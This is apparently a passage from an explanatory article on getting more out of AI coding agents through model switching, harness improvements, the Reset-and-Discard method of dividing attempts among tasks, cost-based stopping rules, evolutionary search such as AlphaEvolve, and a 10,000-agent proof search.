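Switching models can help far more than retrying with the same one. Within four attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 49% of the CWE-bench tasks that GPT-6 Astra had failed four times. A Beta distribution fitted to Astra's results predicts that four more attempts by Astra would have solved only about 12% of them, though differences between the models' safety filters may explain part of the gap.

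Changing the prompt can also help. CIPHER usually generates several plans from the same prompt. When half of them came from a reworded prompt that gave each plan a fixed structure, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points on questions with definite answers but hardly changed on open-ended ones. The gain may have come from more variety among the plans or from the new prompt being better. Choosing carefully among the plans helped much less, and no method was clearly better than picking at random.

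A better harness can help an agent succeed more often on tasks it already solves occasionally, or solve tasks it couldn't solve before. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared original harnesses with versions that another agent had improved, with up to 128 attempts per task.

On 100 legal cases in which a model had to name the criminal charges, the new harness raised gpt-oss-20b's pass@1 by 25 percentage points, mostly on cases the model could already solve. With 64 attempts per case, the model solved 53 cases using the old harness and 56 using the new one, which added seven cases and lost four. A model six times as large, using the old harness, scored 16 points lower on a single attempt than gpt-oss-20b with the new harness, but solved 60 cases with 64 attempts.

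In other cases, the harness did make a new task solvable. To answer one question about a film's producer, an agent had to search for the producer's name and then for an article about him. The old harness repeated the original question as its second search, so it missed the article in all 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name it had just found, reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

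Improving the harness brought limited gains on hard tasks. In a test where agents operated simulated apps, two improved harnesses raised coverage of the hard tasks from 82.5% to 88.9% and 92.1%. But the original harness also reached 92.1% when the model used more reasoning. On hard questions that required several searches, agents using the improved harnesses solved at most 73%, compared with 71% for the original and 78% for a larger model.

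Harness changes seem most likely to help an agent solve new tasks when they let it reach something it couldn't before. They can also hurt performance on other data. When Kim and colleagues used the text-classification harness on three other datasets, coverage with 64 attempts fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

### Dividing attempts among many tasks

After a failure, a programmer with a long list of tasks can also switch to a different one. Since a failure is evidence that a task is hard, it is usually better to make the next attempt on a task with fewer failures.

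In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) propose a method called Reset-and-Discard. The agent tries every task once, removes those it solves, and repeats this with the remaining tasks until the budget runs out. They prove that if attempts are independent, no other way of dividing the budget solves more tasks on average.

Suppose there are 100 tasks whose success rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, for an average of 30%. The budget is 200 attempts.

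| Policy | Tasks solved on average |
|---|---|
| Stay with each task until it is solved | 4 or 5 |
| Move on permanently after five failures | 32 |
| Reset-and-Discard | 43 or 44 |

Staying with each task works so badly because the agent soon reaches one it almost never solves and uses the rest of the budget on it.

Meir and colleagues tested Reset-and-Discard on the 250 attempts per task that Brown and colleagues had recorded for SWE-bench Lite. It needed 536 attempts to solve a fifth of the tasks, while staying with each task needed 13,044. Across several targets, it reduced the number of attempts 18- to 38-fold. But few people would let an agent retry one task hundreds of times before starting the next, so the practical saving is smaller. On HumanEval, with a budget of five attempts per problem, a small Llama model solved 88.2% when it moved on after every failure and 87.3% when it moved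 on after every second failure.

With enough attempts, Reset-and-Discard and the persistent policy solve the same tasks, so the order of attempts matters only when the budget will run out first. False positives from the verifier also reduce Reset-and-Discard's advantage. On grade-school mathematics, with a perfect verifier and an average of one attempt per problem, Reset-and-Discard solved 81% of the problems and the persistent policy solved 34%. When the verifier accepted a quarter of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, the figures were 77% and 68%, because the persistent policy moved on from hard problems when the verifier accepted wrong answers.

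Reset-and-Discard treats all tasks as equally valuable and all attempts as equally expensive. When values or costs differ, the programmer can multiply each task's estimated chance of success by its value, divide by the cost of an attempt, and choose the task with the highest result. If attempts cost the same, a task worth $400 with a 6% chance of success should come before a task worth $50 with a 30% chance.

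The same approach works with two models. A cheap model can go through the whole list first and leave only its failures to an expensive one.

### When to stop

For a single task, another attempt is worth making as long as:

p × V > c

p is the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds, V is the value of success, and c is the cost of the attempt. If a person will otherwise do the job, V is what that person would cost, so the $14 attempt at a $240 job is worth making only if p is above 5.8%.

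The important step is to lower p after every failure. The table uses the same Beta distribution as before.

| Failures so far | Expected value of the next $14 attempt | The same, if 20% of tasks are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $72 | $58 |
| 1 | $36 | $27 |
| 2 | $24 | $17 |
| 3 | $18 | $12 |
| 4 | $14.40 | $10 |
| 5 | $12 | $8 |

The programmer should stop after five failures, or after three if a fifth of such tasks are impossible. Money already spent shouldn't affect this decision, except that the failures it paid for have lowered p, the estimated chance of success.

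With attempts at 4 cents each, the rule would allow about 1,800 of them if no task were impossible. By then, even a good test suite would probably have accepted a wrong solution. If the verifier accepts a share f of wrong attempts, and each costs D to put right, the rule becomes:

p × V > c + (1 − p) × f × D

If f is 1% and D is $240, the limit drops from about 1,800 attempts to 29. For a cheap model, test quality therefore matters much more than the price of an attempt.

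The rule also applies to changing the approach. Half an hour spent clarifying the request costs $60 at $120 an hour. For a job worth $240, the clarification is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points, or by less if it also reduces the number of attempts.

Looking only one step ahead works for fresh attempts, because the estimated chance of success falls with each failure, but it doesn't work for a long continuous run. If a job takes at least ten hours, the chance of finishing in the first hour is zero, so a programmer who looked only one hour ahead would never start the agent. The programmer should instead compare the cost of several more hours with the chance of finishing within them.

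Measured progress can also justify giving an agent more turns. Sun and colleagues' repair agent starts with 480 turns per program and gets up to 120 more only if it has improved on its best version or passed at least 90% of the full set of test cases.

### Searches that keep partial successes

Fresh attempts can't combine improvements found in different failed attempts. Suppose a program needs five separate improvements, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. A fresh attempt finds all five about once in 100,000 tries. If the harness saves each improvement and the agent then looks for the next one, finding all five takes about 50 attempts on average.

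In evolutionary search, an agent proposes a change, a program scores the result, and the harness keeps the best versions as starting points for new changes. The score has to measure partial progress, such as running time or the number of tests passed. If every version is only marked as failed, the harness has no basis for choosing which ones to keep.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy released a small example called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else. Karpathy reported that about 700 experiments produced around 20 useful changes, which together cut the training time of a larger model by about 11%.

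With so many experiments, some changes will look better by luck. If 1% of useless changes improve the score, 700 experiments will produce about seven false improvements. Testing the changes on a larger model, as Karpathy did, helps catch them.

Keeping only the best version can also trap the search, because it discards designs that are slower at first but may have more room for improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025) avoids this by keeping a collection of good but different programs. The user supplies a starting program and code that scores it. The system shows Gemini models some earlier programs with their scores, asks for changes, and adds the promising results to the collection.

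AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. When the researchers removed the evolutionary part and had the models start from the original program every time, the results got worse on both problems they tested.

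A search for a better harness improves only what its score measures. Kim and colleagues found their harnesses by having Claude Opus 5 read the code, scores and logs of earlier versions before proposing new ones. In one run of 40 versions, the version with the best pass@1 was not the one that solved the most questions in 128 attempts. A programmer who plans to make many attempts should therefore score versions by coverage, the share of questions solved at least once.

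### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The strongest case for large search comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them worked the whole time, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

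Thousands of agents will produce far more wrong proofs than people could read, but a proof checker can reject them automatically. It can also confirm intermediate steps, so one agent can safely build on another's result. Mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely, which made the agents less likely to prove the wrong thing.

A good starting idea may have mattered as much as the number of agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a promising approach and might have failed without it.

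Few programming jobs offer such a reliable check. The closest are those with an exact reference or a measurable goal, such as making a program faster without changing its output. The result also has to be worth the cost of the search. At an illustrative $1 per agent-hour, 880,000 hours would cost $880,000. With a 20% chance of success, the search would make sense only if the result were worth more than $4.4 million.
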